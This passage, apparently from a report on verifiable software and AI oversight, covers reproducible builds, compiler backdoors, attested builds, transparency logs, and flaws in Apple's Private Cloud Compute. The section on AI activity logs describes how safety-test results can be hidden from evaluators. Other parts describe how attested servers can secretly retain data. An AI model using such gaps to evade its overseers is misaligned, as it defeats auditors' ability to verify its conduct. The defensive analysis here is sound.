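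Maintainers can ask for exceptions to the "must", and packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now. Levsen expects the team to be fairly lenient with forky and has suggested a target of zero for the release after that. The slides call full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical".

#### Who rebuilds

The migration rule relies on Debian's own rebuilding service, which Levsen runs. In one slide he asks, "Because do you really want to put all your trust in me???" and invites others to set up their own. The Debian Wiki's *known rebuilderd instances* lists only five operators: Levsen, the companies Visar Systems and Evolix, and two people who go by "black" and "cen". Hardware is unlikely to be what stops others, since DebConf's *Holger Levsen* (2025) gives the requirement as one or two modern machines with at least 300 gigabytes of disk space between them.

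Users can make installation depend on the rebuilders' results. A tool for Arch has supported this since 2022, and in November 2025 kpcyrd released an experimental one for Debian. The user chooses some rebuilders, and the tool installs a package only if a set number of them, such as three out of five, confirm it. According to the documentation of *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, the user still has to assume that no group of rebuilders large enough to meet the threshold will collude.

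Software also gets harder to rebuild as it ages. F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps, checks whether it can reproduce an app at the time of publication. Denise Nanni and colleagues later retried 18,904 app versions that had passed, in a study that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in July. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% passed a second time. The main obstacle was missing dependencies, which are other software that the build needs. An evaluator who may have to defend a test result in five years should archive the build tools along with the code.

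### Thompson's compiler

Debian's rebuilders all install the compiler that the official build used, so a backdoor that this compiler inserts would pass every comparison.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture why reading the compiler's source code would not reveal a backdoor. Conill's *Fully bootstrapping Go from source in Wolfi* summarises the attack. An attacker adds two instructions to the compiler's source. One inserts a backdoor whenever the compiler translates a particular program, such as the one that checks passwords. The other inserts both instructions again whenever the compiler translates its own source. The attacker compiles this version, installs it and deletes the instructions from the source. Anyone who then compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another compromised compiler, so the backdoor survives from version to version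 without appearing in the source code.

#### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation describes one way to detect Thompson's trick, using a second, unrelated compiler. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The resulting compiler has different bytes from the suspect, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave the same way. The checker then uses it to compile the suspect's source again and compares the output with what the suspect produces from the same source. If the suspect has no backdoor, the two files are identical. If it carries Thompson's trick, the files differ because only one contains the backdoor.

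Ayer did something similar for Go, starting with version 1.4, whose compiler was still written in C. Ayer compiled it with two C compilers, GCC and Clang, on two versions of Linux, and used each result to build later versions up to 1.20.14. The output was byte-for-byte identical every time, which Ayer thinks makes a compiler backdoor "vanishingly unlikely".

The method works only if the compiler's own build is reproducible and the second compiler does not carry the same backdoor. GCC and Clang are separate projects, but distributors often compile Clang with GCC, so they are not fully independent. An attacker would still have needed to create, years in advance, a backdoor that could pass through both compilers and recognise Go.

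#### Bootstrapping

The other reply is to stop relying on an existing compiler. The checker starts with a program small enough to read byte by byte, uses it to build a slightly more capable one, and repeats this until the chain produces a modern compiler. The chain in GNU Guix, another version of Linux, begins with a program of 357 bytes. The chain in Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, described in the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026), begins with a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Huberdeau's compiler, pnut, can build itself and a small C compiler from readable source files in any standard shell. A checker can therefore combine the two replies by running the chain in several unrelated shells and comparing the results.

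Bootstrapping moves the trust into source code, and somebody has to read all of it, including the old compilers in the middle of the chain. The kernel and processor that run the first small program could also be compromised. Neither reply protects against a backdoor in the source, which is where most of the xz backdoor was.

### Attestable builds

All this rebuilding takes effort, and it protects users only while somebody keeps doing it. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable builds*, propose running the build once, inside a TEE, and having the hardware vouch for it:

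1. A cloud machine starts an open-source system image inside the TEE.
2. The image downloads the source code and records a hash of it, build instructions included.
3. Only then does it start the build, in a sandbox that keeps the build from interfering with the rest of the image. This matters because the build instructions are themselves untrusted code.
4. The hardware signs a statement that covers the system image, the hash of the source and the finished program.
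5. The developer publishes the statement with the program and enters it in a transparency log.

A user can check the statement almost at once without building anything. The developer hardly has to change the project, because stray timestamps no longer matter. Hugenroth and colleagues built the Clang compiler, the Linux kernel and several packages that Debian had struggled to make reproducible this way. Starting up took an extra 42 seconds, and the build itself took about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox.

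In exchange, the user has to trust the hardware maker. One honest rebuilder out of five is enough to report a mismatch, whereas anyone who obtains an attestation key can sign statements about builds that never happened. Researchers have extracted such keys from Intel processors. The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro system, so its users would depend on Amazon for both the cloud service and the attestation. Hugenroth and colleagues consider Nitro's protection slightly weaker than AMD's or Intel's because the trusted parts sit outside the main processor. If a program is also reproducible, developers can avoid depending on one vendor by running attested builds on several vendors' hardware and comparing the results.

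Thompson's problem also remains, because the hardware can confirm which compiler ran but not whether that compiler inserts backdoors. Somebody still has to check that the system image matches its published source, which is easiest if the image is reproducible. Kettle, a newer system by André Arko and Amean Asad that Reproducible Builds covered in May 2026, has a reproducible image for this reason.

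Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus have proposed a method that needs neither rebuilders nor a chip vendor. They run the compiler inside a program that generates a mathematical proof that the compiler produced a given output from a given source. The user then has to trust the proof system instead of a chip, and still has to trust the compiler.

### AI software and closed GPU libraries

Much AI software comes as Python packages, and these rarely rebuild exactly. The July 2026 Reproducible Builds report describes a study by Jens Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, which carried the malicious versions of LiteLLM. The study used two automated tools to rebuild packages, and only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files. The researchers also wrote a program that ignored differences its rules classed as harmless, and it matched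 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had used equivalent source. Such a match is weaker evidence than identical hashes, because the user has to trust those rules.

Docker images, the other common format, are reproducible less often. Oreofe Solarin tried to build images from 2,000 GitHub repositories that included instructions for doing so, and only 56% produced one. Of those, 2.7% were reproducible as they stood and about 21% after changes to the build settings.

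These figures cover software of all kinds, so they may be too high or too low for AI tools. Many programs that run large models also depend on libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN, which speeds up neural networks on the company's graphics processors. Nvidia distributes cuDNN only in compiled form, so outsiders cannot rebuild it from source. Debian's rebuilding service does not attempt to rebuild such libraries. Levsen lists its coverage as the main collection of free software plus firmware, which leaves out the section for other proprietary programs.

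An evaluator can still rebuild everything around the closed library and treat the library as a fixed input, identified by its hash. This shows that the open components were built from their published source and that the evaluator and the company used the same library file, but not what the library does. An attested build could help, since Hugenroth and colleagues designed theirs to support closed source. Nvidia could build a library inside a TEE and publish a statement tying the file to a hash of the secret source. An auditor who had read that source under a confidentiality agreement could then confirm that the published file came from it.

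Open alternatives are easier to check, and volunteers have started making some of them reproducible. *Free software activities in September 2025* (Lamb, 2025) lists reproducibility fixes for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, and for the documentation tools of ROCm, AMD's largely open counterpart to Nvidia's software. Another volunteer, Vagrant Cascadian, uploaded overdue fixes for ROCm's debugging library to Debian in May 2026.

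## Certificate Transparency and the public logs modelled on it

Andrew Ayer checked each rebuilt Go toolchain against a hash in a public log. Logs of this kind were developed in response to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Browsers accept a certificate authority's certificates as proof that they have reached the right website. They trust many authorities, and at the time any of them could issue a certificate for any website without the owner finding out.

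*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the DigiNotar break-in. An intruder entered the company's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it had found and by the end of the month thought it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's sites under google.com. Somebody used this certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of people trying to reach Google, almost all of them in Iran. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses. The certificate came to light on 28 August, when somebody posted its contents publicly.

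The victims' browsers had worked as intended, because the certificate carried DigiNotar's genuine signature. Google could not object to a certificate it had never seen. Even DigiNotar could not tell what it had signed, because the intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates and had tampered with the issuance records stored on them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but warned that there might be more.

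In *Certificate Transparency* (2013), Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper proposed public logs to which authorities would submit every certificate they issue. The log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, the website passes this promise to the browser, and the browser rejects certificates that come without one. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the authority has to log it publicly, where the website's owner can find it. Chrome began to require logging in 2015, and all major browsers now do, according to Blauzvern's *The Architecture of Accountability*.

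### The Merkle tree

A public log would help little if its operator could quietly edit it, as the intruder did with DigiNotar's records. Certificate Transparency prevents this with a Merkle tree, which reduces a list of any length to one hash. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This last hash is the root. Two formulas produce the whole tree, with H as the hash function and the two bars again meaning that one value follows directly after another:

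`leaf = H(0x00 || entry)`

`node = H(0x01 || left || right)`

The log prefixes leaves with the byte 0x00 and internal nodes with 0x01 before hashing them, so that an operator can't pass off two hashes from inside the tree as an entry. The log regularly signs the root hash together with the number of entries and the time. Newer logs call this signed summary a checkpoint.

We can use the toy hash from the earlier examples, the remainder after division by 97, as H. To hash a leaf, we put a 0 in front of its two-digit entry, which leaves the number unchanged, and to hash a node, we put a 1 in front of its two child hashes. Suppose a log has the eight entries 12, 27, 33, 40, 56, 67, 74 and 86.

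| Part of the log | Number to divide by 97 | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | 11227 | 72 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 13340 | 51 |
| Entries 5 and 6 | 15667 | 50 |
| Entries 7 and 8 | 17486 | 26 |
| Entries 1 to 4 | 17251 | 82 |
| Entries 5 to 8 | 15026 | 88 |
| All eight (the root) | 18288 | 52 |

#### Proving that an entry is in the log

Someone who holds the root, 52, wants to check whether the third entry is 33. The log sends them three hashes: 40 for the fourth entry, 72 for the first two entries and 88 for the last four. They combine 33 with 40 to get 51, 72 with 51 to get 82, and 82 with 88 to get 52. This matches the root, so the entry is in the log. If the entry were 34, the same steps would end in 61.

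The checker needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. It needs three hashes for eight entries, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. Each hash in Certificate Transparency is 32 bytes, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates takes less than a kilobyte.

#### Proving that the log has only grown

Suppose somebody saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was 14, made by combining 82 (entries 1 to 4) with 50 (entries 5 and 6). To prove that the eight-entry log extends the six-entry one, the operator sends 82, 50 and 26. The checker combines 82 with 50 and gets the old root, 14, then combines 50 with 26 to get 88, and 82 with 88 to get the new root, 52. The same 82 and 50 lead to both roots, so the first six entries have not changed.

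An operator who had meanwhile changed the third entry from 33 to 34 could not produce such a proof. The hash of the first four entries would be 85 and the new root would be 61. The operator would have to send 82 to reproduce the old root and 85 to reproduce the new one, but the checker uses the same number for both. This proof also grows slowly, to at most 31 hashes for a billion entries.

### Split views and witnesses

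A consistency proof compares two states of the log that the checker has seen, so an operator could evade it by showing different logs to different users, which is called a split view. For example, the operator could show browsers in one country a log containing a false certificate for Google, and show Google and everyone else a log without it. Both logs could grow without ever changing an old entry and pass every check described so far.

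Laurie and colleagues expected users of a log to compare checkpoints with one another, since two conflicting checkpoints signed by the operator prove misconduct. They left the method of exchange to a later document. Newer logs use witnesses. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed, requests a consistency proof from the log when the next one arrives, and countersigns only if the proof is valid. The user's software then rejects any checkpoint without enough countersignatures.

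In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda sets up a log that needs countersignatures from any two of three witnesses. To maintain a split view, the operator would need two signatures for each version, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do.

However, if the people who inspect the log also accept any two signatures, one dishonest witness is enough to make a split view possible. In this example, Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the three witnesses. If inspectors instead require all three signatures, a split view takes two dishonest witnesses. Users and inspectors also need to rely on the same witnesses, because an operator could otherwise show each group's witnesses a different log.

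Independent operators therefore matter more than the number of machines. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built witness devices held by custodians around the world. A single team, Google's TrustFabric, is behind all of them, and the article lists having more independent operators as a goal.

### Four separate checks

Witnesses do not inspect the contents of log entries. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes four checks and warns that people often do only some of them and believe they have verified the log.

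| Check | Who can do it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: is this entry in the log? | The user's software | Users accept something that nobody else can see |
| Consistency: does the new state extend the old one? | Any witness | The operator deletes or alters entries |
| Common view: does everybody see the same log? | Several witnesses together | The operator shows the victims a different log |
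| Inspection: are the entries themselves right? | Somebody who knows what they should say | False entries sit in the log unnoticed |

The same software can perform the first three checks on almost any log. Inspection is the job of a monitor, a person or service that reads every new entry and knows what to look for. In Certificate Transparency, only a website's owner can tell for certain whether a certificate for the site is legitimate. A monitor also has to download the whole log, because it couldn't tell if a search service left out a relevant entry. Transparency.dev compares a log without monitors to a shop's unwatched security cameras, which may show how a theft happened, but only after the thief has left.

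### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts how a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for this address without permission between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025. Fina entered them in the public logs, but the first public report that Cloudflare lists appeared on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate.

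Cloudflare was well placed to notice because it operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. But the monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also owns so many domains that its staff could not review every new certificate by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. It had not switched on the monitor for all its own domains because the alerts were so noisy.

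Even after the public report, the news took two days to reach the right people. Two people reported the problem through Cloudflare's vulnerability reporting programme, but staff misjudged both reports. The company began its investigation on 3 September after a message on a public mailing list. The next morning, Fina revoked the last three valid certificates, one of which had been valid since May.

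Fina said it had meant to test its own systems and had entered the addresses incorrectly. It also said it had kept the private keys under its control and destroyed them, which Cloudflare cannot verify. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. To misuse them, an attacker would have needed to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1 from devices that trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, while Chrome and the software of Apple, Mozilla and Android did not.

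The logs worked, but inspection of them failed. Discovery also took some luck, because Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but most programs that look up addresses do not, so the certificates would have worked just as well with those programs.

### Logs for software

The same design can expose doctored programs as well as false certificates. Apple, for example, logs the software of its Private Cloud Compute servers. The log for USB Armory, a small computer, makes the firmware unusually easy to inspect because each entry identifies the source code and build tools, so anyone can rebuild the firmware and compare hashes.

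#### The Go checksum database

Go programmers reuse modules, packages of code that other people publish. In *Proposal: Secure the Public Go Module Ecosystem*, Cox and Valsorda (2019) suggested a public list of the correct hash for every version of every public module. According to the Go team's *Go Checksum Database*, Go's download tool has consulted this list by default since Go 1.13.

Google fetches each new module version and logs its name, version number and hash. When a programmer downloads the module, the tool requests an inclusion proof and rejects the file if its hash differs from the logged one. Module authors do not have to manage keys. If somebody later changes the code behind an existing version number, the hashes no longer match. A similar log for GitHub components could have exposed the moved Trivy tags.

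Anyone can check the log for a version that appears with two different hashes. A malicious release under a new version number is harder to spot, because only the module's author knows whether it is genuine. Services such as GopherWatch alert authors when a new version of their module appears.

In August 2026 the Go team fixed two flaws in the download tool, as announced in *Go 1.26.6 and Go 1.25.13 are released with 10 security fixes*, a message forwarded by Coopersmith (2026). The Merkle tree was sound, but the tool did not compare everything it needed to. The first flaw, which Valsorda discovered, let a malicious download server get a doctored module past the check. It may have been there from the beginning, since OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (2026) gives no starting version for it. The second flaw let the download server and the database, working together, deliver a module that was not in the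 log. In both cases, a monitor reading the log would have found nothing wrong.

#### Sigstore

Sigstore is a free service for signing software. A project's build system proves its identity, for instance as a particular workflow in a particular GitHub repository, and signs the package with a key that is valid only briefly. Sigstore's log, Rekor, records the signature and the identity. PyPI and npm, the main package site for JavaScript, support such signatures. An entry does not mean that the package is safe, since an intruder can also sign in a project's name, but the project can watch the log for signatures it did not make.

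Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the security company's work on rekor-monitor, a tool for watching the Rekor log. A team at Nvidia tried to watch the log for signatures in Nvidia's name but found this impractical with the first version of Rekor. The team could not search the log for the identity it used, so it had to read every entry. Nvidia's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that the log grew about 50 times faster than the team's scan could read it. The second version delivers entries in large batches, which makes reading roughly 100 times faster, so a single process can keep up.

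Most users still sign to the first version. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that users would move to the second automatically after they had time to upgrade their software. Sigstore has since decided to keep the first version as the default. It hopes to limit disruption, because the second version requires changes to users' software and the coming switch to quantum-resistant cryptography will require more. Projects can already choose the second version, as Nvidia's team did.

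Sigstore's checking tool, Cosign, has had a flaw like the ones in Go. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* explains that older versions could approve a package based on a log entry for something else. An attacker who had stolen a developer's signing identity could have pointed to any existing entry, without creating a new one that the developer might notice.

#### The IETF's general design

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT, a design for logging statements of any kind about a product. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also published Certificate Transparency, released the architecture as a proposed internet standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt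 contains an inclusion proof that anyone with the service's public key can check.

The example statements include security test results and release approvals, so an evaluator could register a signed safety score in the same way. The content can be encrypted, which would suit a confidential evaluation. A receipt shows that the service registered the statement under its rules, not that the statement is true. Services must offer inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so an evaluator should check that a service provides them. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), the companion specification for how programs interact with such a service, was still a draft in May 2026.

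### Logs of AI activity

A company could use the same tools to log safety tests, a model's answers or the actions of AI agents. Blauzvern, who helps maintain Sigstore, mentions many prototypes that issue "receipts" for what agents do.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but it does not require records that an outsider can verify. Colin Winter raised this gap on the Reproducible Builds mailing list in July 2026, arguing that most rules of this type require a company to keep logs but not to show that they are unaltered, so auditors have to rely on the company they are auditing. Wheeler (2026), in *Reproducible verification for retained logs*, replied that any proof of verification should be signed by whoever did the verifying, because people should care only about checks by somebody they trust.

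Article 12 would allow a company to keep its records in an ordinary file on its own servers. Those records would have the same weakness as DigiNotar's, because whoever controls the servers could edit them. The company could fix this at little cost by arranging the records in a Merkle tree and sending each new checkpoint to outside witnesses to sign. An auditor who later received the file could recompute the root and detect any change made after the witnesses had signed.

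The contents could stay private, because the witnesses would see only hashes. But a hash alone wouldn't hide a short entry. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and can reveal the number to the auditor later.

None of this proves that the company entered every event. Suppose it runs a safety test nine times and logs only eight results. If those are the eight entries in the example above, the root is still 52 and every proof works, because the missing result was never part of the calculation. The log would look the same if the ninth test had never taken place. Blauzvern gives the example of a person who logs every meal for a nutritionist, on a slide that shows only question marks for who could verify that the list is complete.

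Certificate Transparency avoids this problem by making unlogged certificates useless in browsers. An evaluator can similarly reject any score from a test that the company did not log before starting it. This works for results the company wants to show, but the company can still run a test without logging it and hide the result if it is bad. Numbering the tests helps only if the company cannot run one without advancing the counter. The program that runs the model could enforce this by writing a log entry before it releases any output, and remote attestation could show that this program was running. The guarantee would cover that machine, but not a second copy of the model on a machine the evaluator does not know about.

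## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Certificate Transparency works because browsers reject unlogged certificates. Apple applies a similar rule to servers in Private Cloud Compute, a service that handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, that are too demanding for a phone or computer. An iPhone sends such a request only to a server whose software appears in a public log. Apple announced the service in June 2024 and launched it that October. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that a Mac uses the service for tasks as ordinary as summarising an email, though the Mac proofreads text locally.

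Apple built Private Cloud Compute to protect users' prompts, not to support safety tests. It is still a useful example for AI oversight because it combines measured boot, remote attestation and a transparency log in a system that serves hundreds of millions of people.

### Apple's five requirements

A server has to decrypt a prompt before a language model can answer it, so encryption alone can't hide the prompt from whoever runs the server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the design, sets five requirements to address this problem.

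| Requirement | Meaning | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards | The server deletes the data after answering, and each restart makes the old contents of its data disk unreadable |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not staff rules | Equipment outside the protected servers never holds the decryption keys |
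| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff cannot get around the protections, even during an outage | The servers have no remote login and no debugging tools |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after one person without attacking the whole system | Requests carry no identity, and only a few servers can decrypt each one |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can examine the software and confirm that the servers run it | Apple publishes a log, the software images and research tools |

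At most cloud services, engineers can log in to a live server to fix a fault and may copy user data while they are there. Apple's rule on privileged access removes this risk. Its servers have no login, so even a thief with an engineer's password could not log in. The only log messages that can leave the server are of types that Apple defined and reviewed in advance.

Non-targetability is meant to limit the harm if a skilled attacker breaks into one server, perhaps by physical means. The attacker should be unable to steer a chosen person's requests to that server, and would get only a small share of all users' requests.

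### One request from start to finish

1. **Apple certifies the server.** Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing the machine. At the data centre, several Apple teams check it again while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys held in the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips.
2. **Apple logs the software.** It enters the measurements of all the code in a release in the transparency log.
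3. **The server starts.** It combines secure boot with measured boot, so it refuses code that Apple has not signed and measures the code it accepts. Nobody can add code while it is running.
4. **The phone obtains tokens.** An identity service confirms that the phone may use the system and gives it a long-lasting token, which the phone exchanges for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs both kinds "blind", meaning that it cannot see what it is signing. It can later recognise its own signature but not whose token it is. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, compares this to buying coins at an arcade, where a machine accepts any valid coin without knowing who bought it.
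5. **The phone checks some servers.** A load balancer, which does not know who is asking, offers a small group of servers. The phone checks that each has a valid certificate and that its attested measurements match a release in the log.
6. **The phone encrypts the request.** It encrypts the key to the request for only those servers that passed. A server running unlisted software would receive nothing it could read.
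7. **A server answers.** The request travels through a relay run by another company, which Mortensen identifies as Cloudflare. The relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token, and the server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

The log's protection depends on the order of steps 5 and 6. If the phone sent the request before checking the server, it could discover a breach but not prevent one.

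### What outsiders receive

Apple publishes the compiled image of every production release, including the operating system. Researchers can compare an image with its log entry to confirm that they are examining the software that the phones accept. The images also contain the unencrypted bootloader and Secure Enclave firmware, which Apple had not offered for any earlier product.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the other material available to researchers. Apple released source code for selected components, under a licence that limits its use. These include the component that creates and checks attestations, the one that runs on the user's device and the one that filters the servers' logs. Apple also supplies a virtual research environment, which runs the server software on a Mac with only minor changes. Researchers can use it to check the transparency log's consistency,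 start any release listed there, send requests to a demonstration model and modify the software to see what happens.

The bug bounty pays up to $50,000 for a leak caused by a configuration mistake, up to $100,000 for running unattested code, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes full control of a server. The bounty works only if Apple can review the reports. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes how unvalidated AI findings filled Apple's queue until the company capped the number of open reports, which raised concerns that credible reports would have to wait.

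### What researchers have found

#### Tokens that the servers did not fully check

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it follows the published protocol, including the step that validates a server's attestation. They then altered the tokens stored on their own machines to see what the servers would accept.

Apple's documentation said the servers verify that a one-time token came from the long-lasting token sent with it. The researchers swapped in tokens from another Mac, and their requests still went through. They could also use a "one-time" token between two and five times. The servers also accepted a long-lasting token with a blank signature, although Apple's published source code contains a check for this.

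None of this exposed anyone's prompts, and an attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token. But the signature check shows the limits of publishing source code. The published code contains the check, so a reader would have concluded that the servers verify the signature, but Apple does not seem to have switched it on.

The researchers also found that each one-time token comes with a value that ties it to the device's long-lasting token. Anyone with all three could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces this risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

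#### A server that could look clean after tampering

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reported a more serious flaw, for which Apple paid the researcher, Drinor, $150,000. A mistake in the server's start-up software let an attacker place files on the writable part of the disk. Drinor used this flaw in the research environment to send the server's operational logs to an outside machine. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the logs showed request identifiers, response times and the lengths of prompts and answers.

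The attestation would not have exposed the tampering because it covered the approved software but not the writable files, which could change how that software behaved. An altered server could therefore present the same measurements as a clean one, and a phone would have accepted it. Asad and colleagues describe the same weakness in launch measurements on AMD's chips. Apple's system had it even though its designers had tried hard to measure everything.

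MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, specifies an attacker "in a privileged network position". Drinor never tested the attack on Apple's production servers. Apple corrected the file handling in release 5E290.3, but the record does not mention any change to what the attestation covers.

The discovery supports Apple's claim of verifiability in one respect, because Drinor found the flaw with tools that Apple had provided. It also shows that a listed, attested release can have a serious flaw.

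#### Which model answered

Apple protects model files against alteration the same way it protects code. This should prevent the kind of attack mentioned in Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), in which the firm's own researchers swap a model's weights as the model loads. But, like any hash of model weights, this protection does not show that the file is the model whose test scores the company published.

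Dittmar and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested the model. Apple offers no public interface for such tests, so the researchers switched off security protections on their own Macs to gain access and sent more than 40,000 requests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported for the same prompting method. They suspected that differences in configuration explained the gap but could not rule out that Apple had benchmarked a slightly different model. They repeated selected requests and compared the answers to confirm that the model stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026.

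### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Apple raised the top award in its general bug bounty to $2 million. In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced in a joint statement that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini. In June, Apple moved part of the service from its own data centres to Google Cloud.

The original servers used Apple's chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new ones use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia graphics processors in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps an append-only record of every machine in the Google part of the fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's chip should not be enough to fake it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering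 the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host machines' software, which outsiders can inspect.

The move therefore reduces dependence on Apple's hardware but adds dependence on the products of three more companies. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Apple repeated its old privacy promise even though the new servers do not include Apple's Secure Enclave. Apple said in June that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview. By October, Apple had not announced their completion on its security blog.

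The service also has more functions than before. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a company that tracks changes to corporate policies, dates a major expansion of Apple's security guide to 7 July 2026. The guide's new contents list includes image generation, descriptions of home security videos and an agent that holds conversations with "bounded cross-request state". Apple's original design kept nothing after each answer, which is a simple rule to check. For this agent, a researcher has to establish what data the server keeps between requests and when it deletes that data.

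In September, Apple introduced Reference Image, a camera mode that produces photographs with proof of their origin. The phone sends the raw picture to Private Cloud Compute, which verifies and develops it. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, asked whether attestation would reveal that such a server was also learning from the photographs. They built two programs on a small mock-up of the system and put both on its approved list. Both programs passed the same checks and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs. But one secretly kept a gradient, numbers used to train a model, from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly.

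The experiment did not involve Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple trains on users' photographs. It also made secret training easier to hide than it would be on the real service, because nobody inspected the approved programs. Apple would have to publish the program's software image, and a researcher might find the training code in it. The phone could not detect that code, because it checks only whether a program is on the list.

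### How far outsiders can verify Apple

In remote attestation terms, the phone is both the verifier and the relying party, and almost everything the phone relies on comes from Apple. Apple certifies the servers, signs the software, supplies the expected measurements through its log and writes the program the phone uses for verification.

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What outsiders can check |
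|---|---|---|
| Hardware and keys | Apple; also Intel, Nvidia and Google for servers on Google Cloud | An outside observer monitors Apple's provisioning, and an accounting firm audits it |
| Server software | Apple | Compiled images match the log; nobody can rebuild them from source |
| Transparency log | Apple | Researchers can check consistency; Apple's announcements name no outside witness |
| Software on the phone | Apple | Researchers can read part of the source and take the program apart |

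#### The log has no known outside witness

Apple's 2024 and 2026 announcements do not name any independent party that countersigns the log. Apple's research tools let anyone check the log's consistency, so a researcher who keeps old copies could detect a deleted entry. But this check would not reveal a split view, in which Apple shows one log to phones and another to researchers.

The relay and the anonymous tokens make it hard to show a false log to one chosen person, because Apple should not know whose phone is making a request. A false log shown to all phones would be easier to produce but also easier to notice. Apple's devices can give their owners a record of the server software they have connected to, so a researcher with an iPhone could compare that record with the public list. This is a reasonable substitute for witnesses if people do it regularly, but nothing in the system requires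 them to.

#### Nobody can rebuild the images

Apple has not released the full source code, and Dittmar and colleagues note that its builds are not reproducible. The compiled files also lack the internal names that would make them easier to read. Outsiders can establish which program a server runs, but they have to work out what it does from machine code. They cannot rebuild the program independently, as Ayer does for Go.

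If an intruder took over Apple's build machine, as happened at SolarWinds, users' phones would accept the infected release, and somebody would have to find the backdoor in the compiled image.

Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of its log entry, or once a relevant update is available if that is sooner. Phones can therefore use a release for weeks before any outsider can examine it.

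#### The audit covers how servers enter service

EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that Apple's controls over provisioning were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part in certifying servers, and each server must pass five checks. The audit does not assess the AI service or the physical security of the outside companies that house some of the machines. Only specified parties may rely on the report, and they do not include ordinary users.

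#### The case that the system constrains Apple

An ordinary cloud company could copy users' prompts by changing a setting, without telling anyone. If Apple decided to do this, or a government ordered it to, it would have three main options, all of them harder.

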